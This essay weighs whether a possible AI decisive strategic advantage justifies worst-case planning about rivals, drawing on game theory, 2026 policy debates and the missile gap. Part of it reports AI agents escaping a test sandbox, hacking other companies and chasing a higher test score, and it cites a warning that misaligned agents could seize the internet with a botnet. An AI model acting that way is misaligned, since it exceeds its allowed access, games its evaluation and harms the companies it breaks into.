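# Whether a possible decisive advantage from AI justifies assuming the worst about rivals

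## What decisive advantage, worst-case planning and restraint mean

Companies in the United States and China are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as able as the best humans across all cognitive work. Some of these companies also aim to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all such work. Some strategists think the first state to build such AI could permanently dominate every other state. If so, they argue, a government cannot wait for solid evidence about its rival and must plan as if the rival were ahead, hostile and violating any agreement it has signed. Critics reply that no agreement to slow down could survive if governments planned this way, and that a government that does so helps start the race it fears.

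### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). He meant technological and other advantages large enough for one actor to achieve "complete world domination". The blogger pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, connects it to another of Bostrom's terms, the "singleton", a permanent world government with a single decision-making body. An actor with such an advantage could create a singleton and use it to "dictate the future".

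Bostrom separates the ability to dominate from the willingness to do it. pimpale objects that an option no leader would ever take hardly counts as an advantage, and proposes a test that requires both. Under this test, an actor has a decisive advantage if it has the power and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own, while continuing its own development. This is easier to apply than "world domination". But Bostrom's version is more useful for deciding how to treat a rival, because what a rival could do and what it wants to do are separate questions, and either could be misjudged.

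Ordinary leads are much weaker than this. A state with a larger economy can outspend its rivals, and a state with better aircraft may win a war over a strait, but the loser still has its government, its laboratories and perhaps its nuclear missiles, and it can try to catch up. Under mutually assured destruction, neither side can gain by striking first, because the victim can still retaliate and do unacceptable damage. One side can therefore be far richer and better armed than the other and still be unable to dictate to it.

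A decisive strategic advantage would have to remove at least one of the conditions for deterrence. According to pimpale, these are leaders who are able and willing to order a second strike, weapons that survive to carry it out, and damage that the attacker cares about. An attack that disabled every missile silo and submarine at once would eliminate the weapons, while a near-perfect missile defence would prevent the damage. Much of the disagreement about AI and decisive advantage is about whether any AI system could do such things, and how soon.

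The closest historical case that pimpale finds is the early Cold War, roughly the late 1940s to the mid-1950s, when only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Several hawks, including senior officers, argued for a preventive war before the Soviet Union caught up. President Eisenhower balked at the number of dead: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." The one state that came near a decisive advantage did not use it, and soon lost it. This single case is weak evidence about what a different government would do with a bigger lead.

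The idea is now part of the background to much AI policy, though often not by name. pimpale notes that President Trump's AI Action Plan describes AI development as a "race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Dominance could mean an ordinary lead, such as selling the most software and setting the technical standards, or it could mean a decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense. The case for assuming the worst about a rival depends on the second meaning.

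### Worst-case planning and its three objects

Worst-case planning means choosing as if the most dangerous possibility about a rival were true, whatever its probability. Ordinary caution still takes the probability into account. Suppose an intelligence agency sees a 5% chance that a rival has a secret model a year ahead of anything public. A cautious planner would give that possibility a lot of weight, because the consequences could be terrible, but would do more if the chance rose to 50%. A worst-case planner would do the same thing in both cases.

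A planner can assume the worst about a rival's capability (it may be ahead), its intentions (it may seek domination) and its compliance (it may be cheating on an agreement). Each assumption depends on different evidence, and a planner can make any one of them without the others.

**Capability.** A British planner could assume that American companies hold unreleased models far more capable than any public model, without expecting America to attack or break a treaty. That assumption would be a reason for Britain to improve its intelligence about AI and its network defences.

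**Intentions.** An American planner could be confident that China is well behind and that inspectors would catch any cheating, yet assume that the Chinese government would use superintelligence to dominate others if it got it. This planner has a reason to protect the American lead (the gap between two actors' AI capabilities, usually given in months), but it is much less clear that they have a reason to hurry.

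**Compliance.** A planner could think that the rival is behind and has no plan to dominate anyone, yet still assume that it will secretly train models beyond an agreed limit. If the rival suspects the other side of doing the same, fear would be motive enough. This planner most needs a way to inspect. The danger is breakout, which means cheating on or leaving an agreement and gaining a large advantage before others can respond. A rival that cheats from far behind may not come close to gaining such an advantage.

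Assuming all three goes much further than assuming one. If a planner gave each a 20% chance and treated them as independent, the chance of all three together would be under 1%. They are probably linked, because a government bent on domination is also more likely to cheat, so the combined chance would be higher. Still, evidence for one is often only weak evidence for the others.

### Restraint agreements and three dilemmas

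A restraint agreement is a mutual commitment by rivals to slow, cap or pause the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Slowing could mean requiring a period of testing before a company trains or releases a stronger model. A cap could limit the computing power used in one training run, or the share of AI research that a company may hand over to AI. A pause would temporarily stop all training of stronger models. None of these measures would require anyone to give up models they already have.

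The main reason to want such an agreement is the danger of racing, which means speeding up one's own frontier AI mainly to beat a rival, and giving up some safety to do so. Racing makes it more likely that an AI system will escape the control of the people who built it. This loss of control could harm both rivals, whichever of them built the system.

International relations and game theory supply three standard accounts of why restraint is hard even when both sides would gain from it.

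- In a **security dilemma**, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state less safe. The other state responds in kind, and both can end up worse off although neither meant to attack.
- In a **prisoner's dilemma**, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
- In a **trust dilemma**, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers to cooperate if the other does and to defect if the other defects.

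An outsider can easily confuse a prisoner's dilemma with a trust dilemma, because in both nobody wants to be the only one to cooperate. They differ in what a side would do if it were sure of the other's restraint. A side in a prisoner's dilemma would take advantage and press ahead, so an agreement needs penalties. In a trust dilemma it would hold back too, and good enough assurance might be enough to secure cooperation.

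### Why the question is live in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In this small-scale loss of control, the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. One of the companies, Hugging Face, contained the intrusion by itself days before OpenAI traced the activity to its own testing, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

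A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger thezvi reproduced the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and put the number of signatures at 1,224. The signers included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They warned that automating AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and wrote that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

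Axios described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. The experts behind Nolan's report explained that no company can credibly slow down by itself, because it would risk losing ground to less careful rivals. That explanation fits a trust dilemma just as well. The letter is some evidence for the trust dilemma, since people who meant to exploit a rival's restraint would have little reason to ask for tools that could verify their own restraint. But signing a letter takes little effort, and most of the signers do not decide what their companies do.

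In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason was that AI had begun to contribute heavily to building the next generation of AI. The other was that the July incident suggested what a more capable group of misaligned agents might do. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it on alignment.

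Under the essay's plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Each frontier company would give a team of these evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic committed to do whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". Only this last step would be a restraint agreement between rival states, and Amodei acknowledged that some of the steps may be much harder than others.

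In November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The outline has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems taking over the design of their own successors), and pacing the frontier. Amodei still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and wanted the United States to keep its export controls while it talked to China.

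Worst-case planning can concern a rival's intentions, capability or compliance, and Amodei treats the three differently. He assumes something close to the worst about the intentions of authoritarian governments. He assumes nearly the opposite about their capability, since he takes an American lead for granted in the September essay. He treats compliance as something to verify. A person can distrust a rival's aims a great deal and still look for an agreement with it.

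In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to the September essay. Karpf objected to an industry policing itself under a plan from the company that was winning the commercial race. Earlier in September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws had called coordinated pacing probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, in a letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026).

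David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, raised a different objection. He told the companies to slow down by themselves if they wanted to and to stop asking for anything in return, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He thinks product liability should discipline AI companies, rather than a system of government approval. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he added, "I think this is becoming a panic." Sacks doesn't address the companies' stated reason for wanting help, which is that any company that slowed down alone would fall behind. Liability might change that between American companies if they came to fear lawsuits more than losing, but it would have much less effect on a laboratory in Beijing.

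China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that China and the United States had held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During President Xi Jinping's state visit that week, the two sides agreed to establish a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

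It is unclear whether the US and China held the round of AI talks planned for November. On 11 November, the Russian state agency reported a speech by the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, in Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). According to the headline, the two countries had launched a new round, but Bessent described preparations. He said that work on the round had begun and that the governments were setting up direct channels so that either could warn the other of a serious incident. The talks were still due on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), and neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. No reports of a meeting or its results seem to have appeared by early December. The two sides may have postponed the round or met without announcing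 it.

Even if they met, the September agreement would not limit what either country may build. It is an agreement to talk and to pass on warnings, so a government that expects its rival to cheat can sign it at little risk. A restraint agreement would require much more trust or much better inspection, and the two camps disagree on this point.

Supporters of worst-case planning claim that a government must act as if its rival were ahead, hostile and cheating, even when the evidence is weak, because a rival's decisive strategic advantage could never be undone. Critics claim that acting this way makes every restraint agreement impossible and helps to bring about the race the government fears.

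## The argument for assuming the worst

Few people who want to win the AI race have written out every step of their reasoning. The strongest form of the argument has six premises.

1. Powerful AI may give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage.
2. A state that loses to such an owner cannot undo the loss.
3. A state cannot reliably observe its rival's progress or intentions.
4. A state that finds out late that its rival is ahead has no time to recover.
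5. Preparing too much costs little compared with losing.
6. Racing is the preparation that protects.

The conclusion is that a state should race now, even if it has little evidence that its rival is ahead or hostile.

The worst-case argument assumes less about what a rival is doing than the ordinary case for racing does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) traces the ordinary case to four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, sole control of it gives a decisive advantage, a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and some other actor is racing or is likely to. Evidence could refute the last of these. In the worst-case version, a planner only has to think that the rival may be racing and that nobody could be sure of noticing. Pointing out that nobody has seen a Chinese crash programme is therefore a good reply to the ordinary case but does little to weaken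 the worst-case one.

### Why someone might believe the premises

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the fullest defence of this argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, so that a century of military progress might take less than a decade. He uses the Gulf War to show what a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology can do. The American-led coalition destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive.

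Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison is weak evidence about deterrence. Aschenbrenner addresses deterrence separately, arguing that better sensors could find the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. He thinks a lead of only months might be enough if AI systems improved themselves sufficiently fast. Katzke and Futerman (2024), who oppose a race in *The Manhattan Trap*, also think very rapid progress is necessary, because other states could build their own systems and keep up if AI improved a state's military power only gradually.

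The case for irreversibility is mostly about dictators. Coups and popular revolts have long threatened dictators, and Aschenbrenner points out that a robotic army and police force, programmed to obey one leader, would never join either. Foreign powers have also ended dictatorships by defeating them, but a decisive advantage over every other state would rule that out.

Michael Kuiken is a member of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In an interview for Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), he recalled telling fellow commissioners to assume that "at any time we are going to be surprised" by how advanced China is. He added that they shouldn't rely on the intelligence agencies to tell them if China was further ahead than they had thought.

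Aschenbrenner gives a reason why even good intelligence about Chinese research might mislead. He thought in 2024 that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal their key algorithms or the weights of a finished model (the numbers learned in training). Theft can save years of research, so a rival's capability could jump with little warning. A state would also want to know its rival's intentions, but Aschenbrenner writes, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party). He argues from the party's record, including the detention of a million Uyghurs and the suppression of Hong Kong, that nobody should count on its restraint.

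His support for the fourth premise, that a latecomer has no time to recover, is weaker. He writes that being months behind on AGI could mean being left behind permanently. But he also describes how Google looked far behind OpenAI when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and was competing seriously a year and a half later. He uses the example to warn that China could catch up, but it equally suggests that the United States could recover from a late start. The premise requires AI progress to become so fast that a gap grows more quickly than a latecomer can close it.

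The fifth premise, that over-preparing does little harm, gets some support from two arguments that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute to advocates of racing. The first is that faster progress would bring the benefits of AI sooner, such as cures for diseases and economic growth. The second is that it might speed up alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their designers intend, because researchers need capable models to study and could use them as assistants. On this view, a state that races against a threat that turns out not to exist still benefits. But racing also raises the risk of losing control of AI, and if that risk is large, the premise is false.

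Aschenbrenner supports the last premise by arguing that a lead protects against accidents as well as against China. A country two years ahead could spend six months on extra safety work at a critical moment, while a country two months ahead could not. He would offer China a deal only once it was clear that America would win. China would accept nonproliferation and safety rules in exchange for a promise of noninterference and a share of AI's peaceful benefits.

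### Why a small probability is enough

Someone can accept all of this and still think that the rival is probably behind and fairly cautious. Let p be the probability that the worst case happens if the state does not prepare, L the loss if it does, and C the cost of preparing. The state should prepare whenever

p × L > C.

Suppose that p is 2%, L is 100 and C is 1, in any units, so that losing would be a hundred times as bad as paying for the preparations. The expected loss from doing nothing is 0.02 × 100 = 2, which is twice the cost of preparing. So the state should prepare, even though there is a 98% chance that the danger would never have arrived. The break-even probability is C divided by L, which is 1% here and would be 0.1% if losing were a thousand times as bad as preparing.

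A planner can reach a 2% chance of domination by a rival without being alarmist. Suppose the planner sees a 20% chance that AI will give any state a decisive advantage. If it does, the planner sees a 25% chance that the rival will get there first unless the planner's own state prepares, and then a 40% chance that the rival will use the advantage to dominate. Multiplying these gives 2%. The planner expects each step not to happen but still has a reason to prepare. To change the planner's mind, a critic would have to bring the product below 1%. Rivals are hard to observe, and evidence about a possible secret programme, or about what a government will want in five years, is rarely good enough to justify that much confidence.

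The inequality doesn't show why the state has to pay now. If it could wait for a clear warning and still recover completely, it would pay only in the 2% of cases in which the warning came. Even if a late crash programme cost twenty times as much as preparing now, the expected cost of waiting would be 0.02 × 20 = 0.4, compared with 1 for preparing now. With these numbers, the conclusion depends as much on the claim that a latecomer cannot recover as on the size of the loss.

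There is also a hidden assumption that preparing removes the whole danger. If it removes only a fraction r, the condition becomes

r × p × L > C.

In the example, this way of preparing just breaks even when r is one half, and it loses more than it saves when r is lower. Anyone who says that racing protects is claiming that r is high for racing.

A planner who used this inequality would stop preparing if p fell to 0.5%, so it is not yet worst-case planning in the strict sense. But as L grows, the break-even probability shrinks towards zero, and a planner who treats the loss as unlimited will prepare at any probability above zero. Aschenbrenner writes that if America and its allies fail to win, "we risk it all", which, taken literally, implies that no probability is too small to act on.

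### Facts, values and decision rules

People who disagree about this argument may disagree about different things, and new intelligence about Chinese AI would resolve only some of those disagreements.

| Premise | Kind of claim | What it turns on |
|---|---|---|
| AI may give a decisive advantage | Empirical | How quickly AI could produce new weapons, and whether nuclear forces would survive them |
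| The loss cannot be undone | Empirical, plus a value judgement | Whether domination would last, and how bad it would be |
| A rival cannot be observed reliably | Empirical | What spies, satellites and inspectors can detect |
| A latecomer cannot recover | Empirical | How fast the leader pulls away |
| Over-preparing costs little by comparison | Empirical, plus a value judgement and a decision rule | The costs and dangers of preparing, and how to weigh them against an unlikely loss |
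| Racing protects | Empirical | How the rival responds, and how well other preparations work |

The value judgements affect L and C, so two people could agree on every fact about data centres and submarines and still weigh L and C differently. Someone who thinks domination by a foreign power would be terrible but survivable, and human extinction far worse, will set L lower relative to the cost of a race that makes an AI catastrophe more likely. A person who would rather risk extinction than accept permanent tyranny will set it higher.

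The decision rule is easier to miss because it is only implied by the words "by comparison". The comparison above multiplies each loss by its probability. A planner who ignores probabilities below some cut-off would do nothing about a 0.1% danger, however large the loss. Maximin, the rule that picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, ignores probabilities altogether. Planners using these rules could reach different decisions from the same estimates.

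Supporters of racing often add another value judgement, that an American victory would be good for the world. Mateusz, who wrote for the research group Convergence Analysis, makes this one of four separate theses:

- Some possible AI technology would give a superpower a decisive advantage.
- It would be good, other things equal, for the United States to get that advantage first.
- The United States could get it soon enough to justify the investment.
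- Trying to get it is still America's best bet after rivals have reacted.

Mateusz thinks people usually debate the last thesis and pay less attention to the others. The worst-case argument works without the second thesis, because a government that wants only to avoid domination has as much reason to worry as one that wants to spread its values. A planner in Beijing could therefore accept all six premises with the countries' names swapped, and would reach the same conclusion.

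### Who makes the argument, and who only calls for victory

Aschenbrenner comes closest to stating the whole argument. He says that Americans must "operate under the assumption that we will face a full-throated Chinese AGI effort". The assumption is about what China will do later; in 2024 he thought its models were at best comparable to those of second-tier American laboratories, and that Western companies would stay well ahead if they could keep their secrets. He is more pessimistic about whether countries would comply with an international safety treaty. He calls such a treaty "fanciful" because each side could gain so much by breaking out of it and would fear that the other was about to do so.

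He doesn't fit the fifth premise very well. He never describes a race as low-risk, and he warns that a close one would leave no margin for safety and might end in a pyrrhic victory, but he thinks losing would be worse. He doesn't estimate the probability of the worst case, so readers can't tell whether he thinks it is likely, or unlikely but important. Lawfare noted when the essays appeared that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis. That gives him a financial interest in being believed, though it has no bearing on whether the premises are true.

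The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission gave the idea official standing. In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of its annual report, the commissioners asked Congress for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. They wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a defence priority rating for the project's supplies. They argued that a country leading in key technologies, particularly those that favour the first mover, would tip the balance of power towards itself, which is a much weaker claim than that it would dominate everyone permanently. They also found that the United States led the world in AI models and total computing power. According to Mateusz, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commissioners cited no evidence that the Chinese government intended to develop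 AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

The worst-case reasoning is clearer in Kuiken's interview three months later. He had used the likelihood of surprise to persuade the other commissioners, and he thought it "critical" for the United States to be the first mover. When Axios asked about loss of control, he replied that he would rather the American government had this capability than the Chinese government, and that there were "definitely risks along the way". Kuiken based his argument on the difficulty of observing rivals and the need to act early, but he didn't weigh the dangers of racing against those of losing.

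*Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, makes a version of the argument that takes the downside more seriously. It calls for the "Free World" to win the AGI race and also to avert the existential risks that the winner would still face.

Most political statements offer much less argument. For example, the introduction to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which the think tank CNAS reprinted with comments in *Noteworthy* (2025), calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race" because the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. That describes an ordinary lead rather than a decisive one. The plan compares the AI race to the space race, and the Soviet Union kept its independence and its missiles after losing the race to the Moon in 1969.

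Nor did they assume that China was secretly ahead. The summary of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* on the government's website describes America as the current leader in data centre construction, computing hardware and models. The plan does tell agencies to collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, which suggests that officials don't think such projects are impossible to observe. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS called it "a major gap" that the United States has no standing capacity to identify new strategic technologies and compare itself with its competitors. This suggests that better staffing and organisation could help address the third premise. When the White House (2025) announced the plan, Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said that winning the race was "non-negotiable", citing prosperity and security. Rubio did not mention what China might be hiding.

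Opponents of a slowdown in 2026 mostly spoke in the same way. A day after Amodei's September call to slow down, President Trump said that the United States was leading China and should stay there, "because whoever wins AI wins", as Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. Those last four words could be a summary of the first two premises or just a slogan. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that losing America's edge would threaten national security. Two days later he ruled out a moratorium for the same reason, while the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted AI companies held accountable but thought it important to stay ahead, according to Reuters reports that Qi (2026) relayed in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*. David Sacks had warned in June that the American lead was only six to nine months and that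 overregulation could lose it, as Moriarty (2026) reported in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*.

All of them want to protect a lead they believe America has, and none of these statements depends on China being secretly ahead or breaking an agreement. Trump and Sacks also disagree with Aschenbrenner about how dangerous racing is. Trump said that people were warning about "things that won't happen", and Sacks had called the fears a panic. If they are right, racing adds little danger, and even a modest advantage would justify it. Aschenbrenner thinks the race itself is very dangerous, so he can justify it only if losing would be catastrophic.

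### Accepting the danger without accepting the race

The first five premises, if true, give a state a reason to spend a good deal on a remote danger, but they don't establish which measures it should choose. In the example where doing nothing has an expected loss of 2, suppose that racing costs 1 and removes 70% of the danger. It saves 1.4, for a net gain of 0.4. If protecting the laboratories against theft costs 0.2 and removes 40% of the danger, it saves 0.8, for a net gain of 0.6. Racing is then better than doing nothing but worse than protecting the laboratories. Doing both would also be worse than security alone, because security would leave an expected loss of 1.2, of which racing could remove only 0.84 at a cost of 1.

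These numbers are invented, but the choice is real even for Aschenbrenner, the best-known advocate of racing. He expects China to catch up largely by stealing American algorithms or model weights, and his first priority is securing the laboratories, which a government could do without training its next model any sooner.

Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival. They conclude that, instead of racing, governments should agree not to build it and have ways to check on each other. They argue that a rival who saw such a system coming would have a reason to attack before it was finished, and that a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it. For part of their paper, Dung and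 Hellrigel-Holderbaum also grant the main assumptions behind racing, and argue that racing would still harm the country that did it.

The two papers model the choice differently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the pro-racing view as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and the other side 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 0. Katzke and Futerman describe a trust dilemma instead, which fits the worst-case argument better. In that argument, a state races only because it fears losing, so it would have no reason to race if it were certain of its rival's restraint. The choice is a prisoner's dilemma only if the state also wants the decisive advantage for itself.

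Other writers would prepare by bargaining. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) proposes that the United States threaten throttling to get China to accept a mutual deal on pacing. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would work without trust.

Amodei's position has moved in this direction. In a 2024 essay that Katzke and Futerman quote, he wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". By autumn 2026 he was asking American companies to slow down, though he still wanted to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first.

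## Missile counts, the missile gap and the German bomb

American officials assumed the worst about enemy weapons several times in the 1940s and 1950s, and some of their estimates were very wrong. Critics of an AI race see this as a warning. Its advocates can reply that a government might never recover from misjudging a rival's lead in AI, whereas it can miscount a rival's missiles by hundreds without coming to harm.

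### Why a few hundred missiles might not matter

In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), Robert McNamara, then the US defence secretary, explained why the US could misjudge missile counts without losing its deterrent. American policy depended on deterrence by retaliation, which he called "assured destruction". He said that US forces on alert carried more than 2,200 nuclear weapons, and that 400 of them, delivered on the Soviet Union, would destroy over a third of its population and half its industry. A Soviet attack could therefore destroy four-fifths of those weapons and still leave about 440.

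McNamara thought that security depended on assuming "a worst plausible case" about Soviet capabilities and intentions. He could do this because the United States had so many weapons to spare. He even thought it hardly mattered whether Soviet leaders wanted the ability to disarm the United States, since he would keep enough weapons to retaliate either way.

Once two nuclear rivals can each retaliate after being attacked, one side's lead in missiles can grow a long way with little effect on the other's security. Security falls substantially only when the leading side has so many accurate missiles that it could destroy nearly all the other's retaliatory weapons at once. Well short of that point, a planner can misjudge the rival's lead by several hundred missiles and still be safe.

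On the worst-case view, a rival with a short lead in AI can do fairly little, but a rival whose lead passes some threshold can dominate everyone else for good. If planners knew where the threshold was, they could relax whenever the rival was well short of it. They don't know, so each extra month of lead raises the chance, as far as they can tell, that the rival has passed it. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and 24 months, each extra month of lead within that range adds about four percentage points to the chance that the rival can dominate. Misjudging the lead by six months would then put their estimate of that chance off by 25 points.

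### The missile gap

McNamara's flat line describes the late 1960s. Ten years earlier, American planners thought they were close to a cliff.

The United States then relied for retaliation mainly on the bombers of Strategic Air Command, which it kept at a small number of bases. In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, the Security Resources Panel (1957) gave President Eisenhower a secret report, now usually called the Gaither Report. The panel feared that by 1959 the Soviet Union could attack with intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), to which the bombers would be "almost completely vulnerable". In *Presentation by McMillan to Eisenhower*, McMillan counted about 40 American targets that such an attack would have to hit, and he expected about 140 as the United States added bases and control centres. With so few targets, a few hundred missiles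 could have decided a war.

A disarming first strike would have been a decisive strategic advantage, because it would have left the victim almost nothing to retaliate with. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter made a related point in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, against people who simply compared the sizes of the two arsenals. He wrote that one outdated bomb might destroy a great many jets and missiles, so the important question was whether a country could strike second. The missile gap is a better comparison for AI than the arsenals of 1967, because planners believed there was a threshold for winning and that a rival they could barely observe was about to cross it.

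US intelligence agencies badly overestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a study published by the CIA, Raymond Garthoff compared declassified forecasts with what the Soviet Union built. In December 1957 the agencies forecast up to 500 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, but the actual number was four. Air Force intelligence went further, and in June 1961 it still expected up to 1,150 by mid-1965 and 1,450 by mid-1966. The Soviet force levelled off at 209 between 1963 and 1965, and didn't reach 1,450 until 1971. Army and Navy intelligence made lower and more accurate forecasts throughout.

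The agencies also drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence. When Soviet engineers stopped testing ICBMs for a long period in 1958 and 1959, the CIA, the Army and the Navy thought the engineers had run into technical problems. The Air Force thought the missile already worked and the Soviets were deploying it. If a planner counts both tests and the absence of tests as signs of danger, almost nothing short of direct observation can change his or her mind. Satellites provided that observation in 1961, when their photographs showed that Soviet leaders had decided to wait for a better missile.

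A similar scare about bombers had only just ended. Between 1955 and 1957, US intelligence agencies forecast 700 to 800 Soviet heavy bombers. The Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus about 50 fitted out as tankers. In 1954 the agencies had also expected up to 850 refuelling tankers by 1959, but the Soviets acquired about 70. According to Garthoff, analysts had too little information and assumed that Soviet planners shared American priorities. Photographs from U-2 spy planes helped the CIA correct the bomber forecast by 1958, just as fear of a missile gap was growing.

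McNamara, who took office in 1961, recalled the episode in the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*. He thought the Air Force had misinterpreted very limited data and that nobody had meant to mislead. Still, the Air Force stood to run many of the missiles the United States would build in response, and Garthoff judges that institutional interests affected the military services' estimates more than the CIA's.

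Air Force intelligence assumed the worst about Soviet intentions too. In February 1960 its chief formally dissented from the other agencies, arguing that Soviet leaders wanted a superiority so decisive that they could impose their will by threats or end the United States as a world power. In December the Air Force warned of a critical 24 months in which the Soviets might press their advantage. The Cuban missile crisis came within that time, but Garthoff traces it to Soviet weakness in strategic weapons, and the Soviet Union backed down.

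Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war planning at RAND in those years, thought the true count of four missiles was also evidence about Soviet intentions. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) quotes his reasoning at length. The Soviet Union could have built many more missiles in the three years after its first successful test, and Ellsberg thought this was its only chance to gain a disarming force. In his view, its failure to do so "virtually demolished" the belief that it was set on world conquest like Hitler. That conclusion may be too strong, since Garthoff's evidence suggests that technical trouble with the first missile was part of the reason so few were built. A government that wanted a first-strike force but couldn't yet build a good one might have behaved in much the same way.

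### What the extra insurance cost

Garthoff explains that analysts tended to favour high estimates because they believed underestimating the most threatening case could bring disaster and defeat, while overestimating it would only mean buying too much insurance. Advocates of an AI race reason the same way when they claim that preparing too much does little harm compared with losing.

The reasoning may be sound for a president deciding how many missiles to buy, but it is a bad way to estimate how many the other side has. Garthoff notes that nobody directly asked whether American policy should deal with the most likely threat or the most dangerous one. Policymakers should have decided this, but analysts sometimes decided it for them by raising their estimates. A president who read "up to 500" couldn't tell how much of that number came from evidence and how much was a margin of safety, and might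 then add another margin. In the earlier inequality, p × L > C, the analysts raised the probability p because the loss L would be so large, so anyone who then multiplied p by L counted the size of the loss twice.

The United States could afford to insure against a Soviet missile lead. The Security Resources Panel estimated that its most urgent measures would cost $19 billion over five years, or about $3.8 billion a year, a tenth of the existing defence budget. It proposed another $25 billion for fallout shelters and other protection for civilians. Some of the urgent spending would protect the bombers by keeping them ready to take off within minutes, spreading them over more airfields and building shelters for them. Some would go towards matching the expected Soviet missiles, including by raising the planned first force of American ICBMs from 80 to 600.

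A defender of worst-case planning can fairly argue that these precautions were worthwhile when they protected the ability to retaliate. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 missiles in underground silos and 41 missile submarines, and on this view those forces made later miscounts harmless. With only about 40 targets to defend, the United States also had reason to disperse its bombers even if it expected a modest number of Soviet missiles. It is much less clear that it needed 600 ICBMs in a hurry to match a force that did not exist. The buildup also did more than cost money, since, as Garthoff points out, American forces and fears partly shaped the threat that analysts were trying to measure.

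### The race against a German bomb

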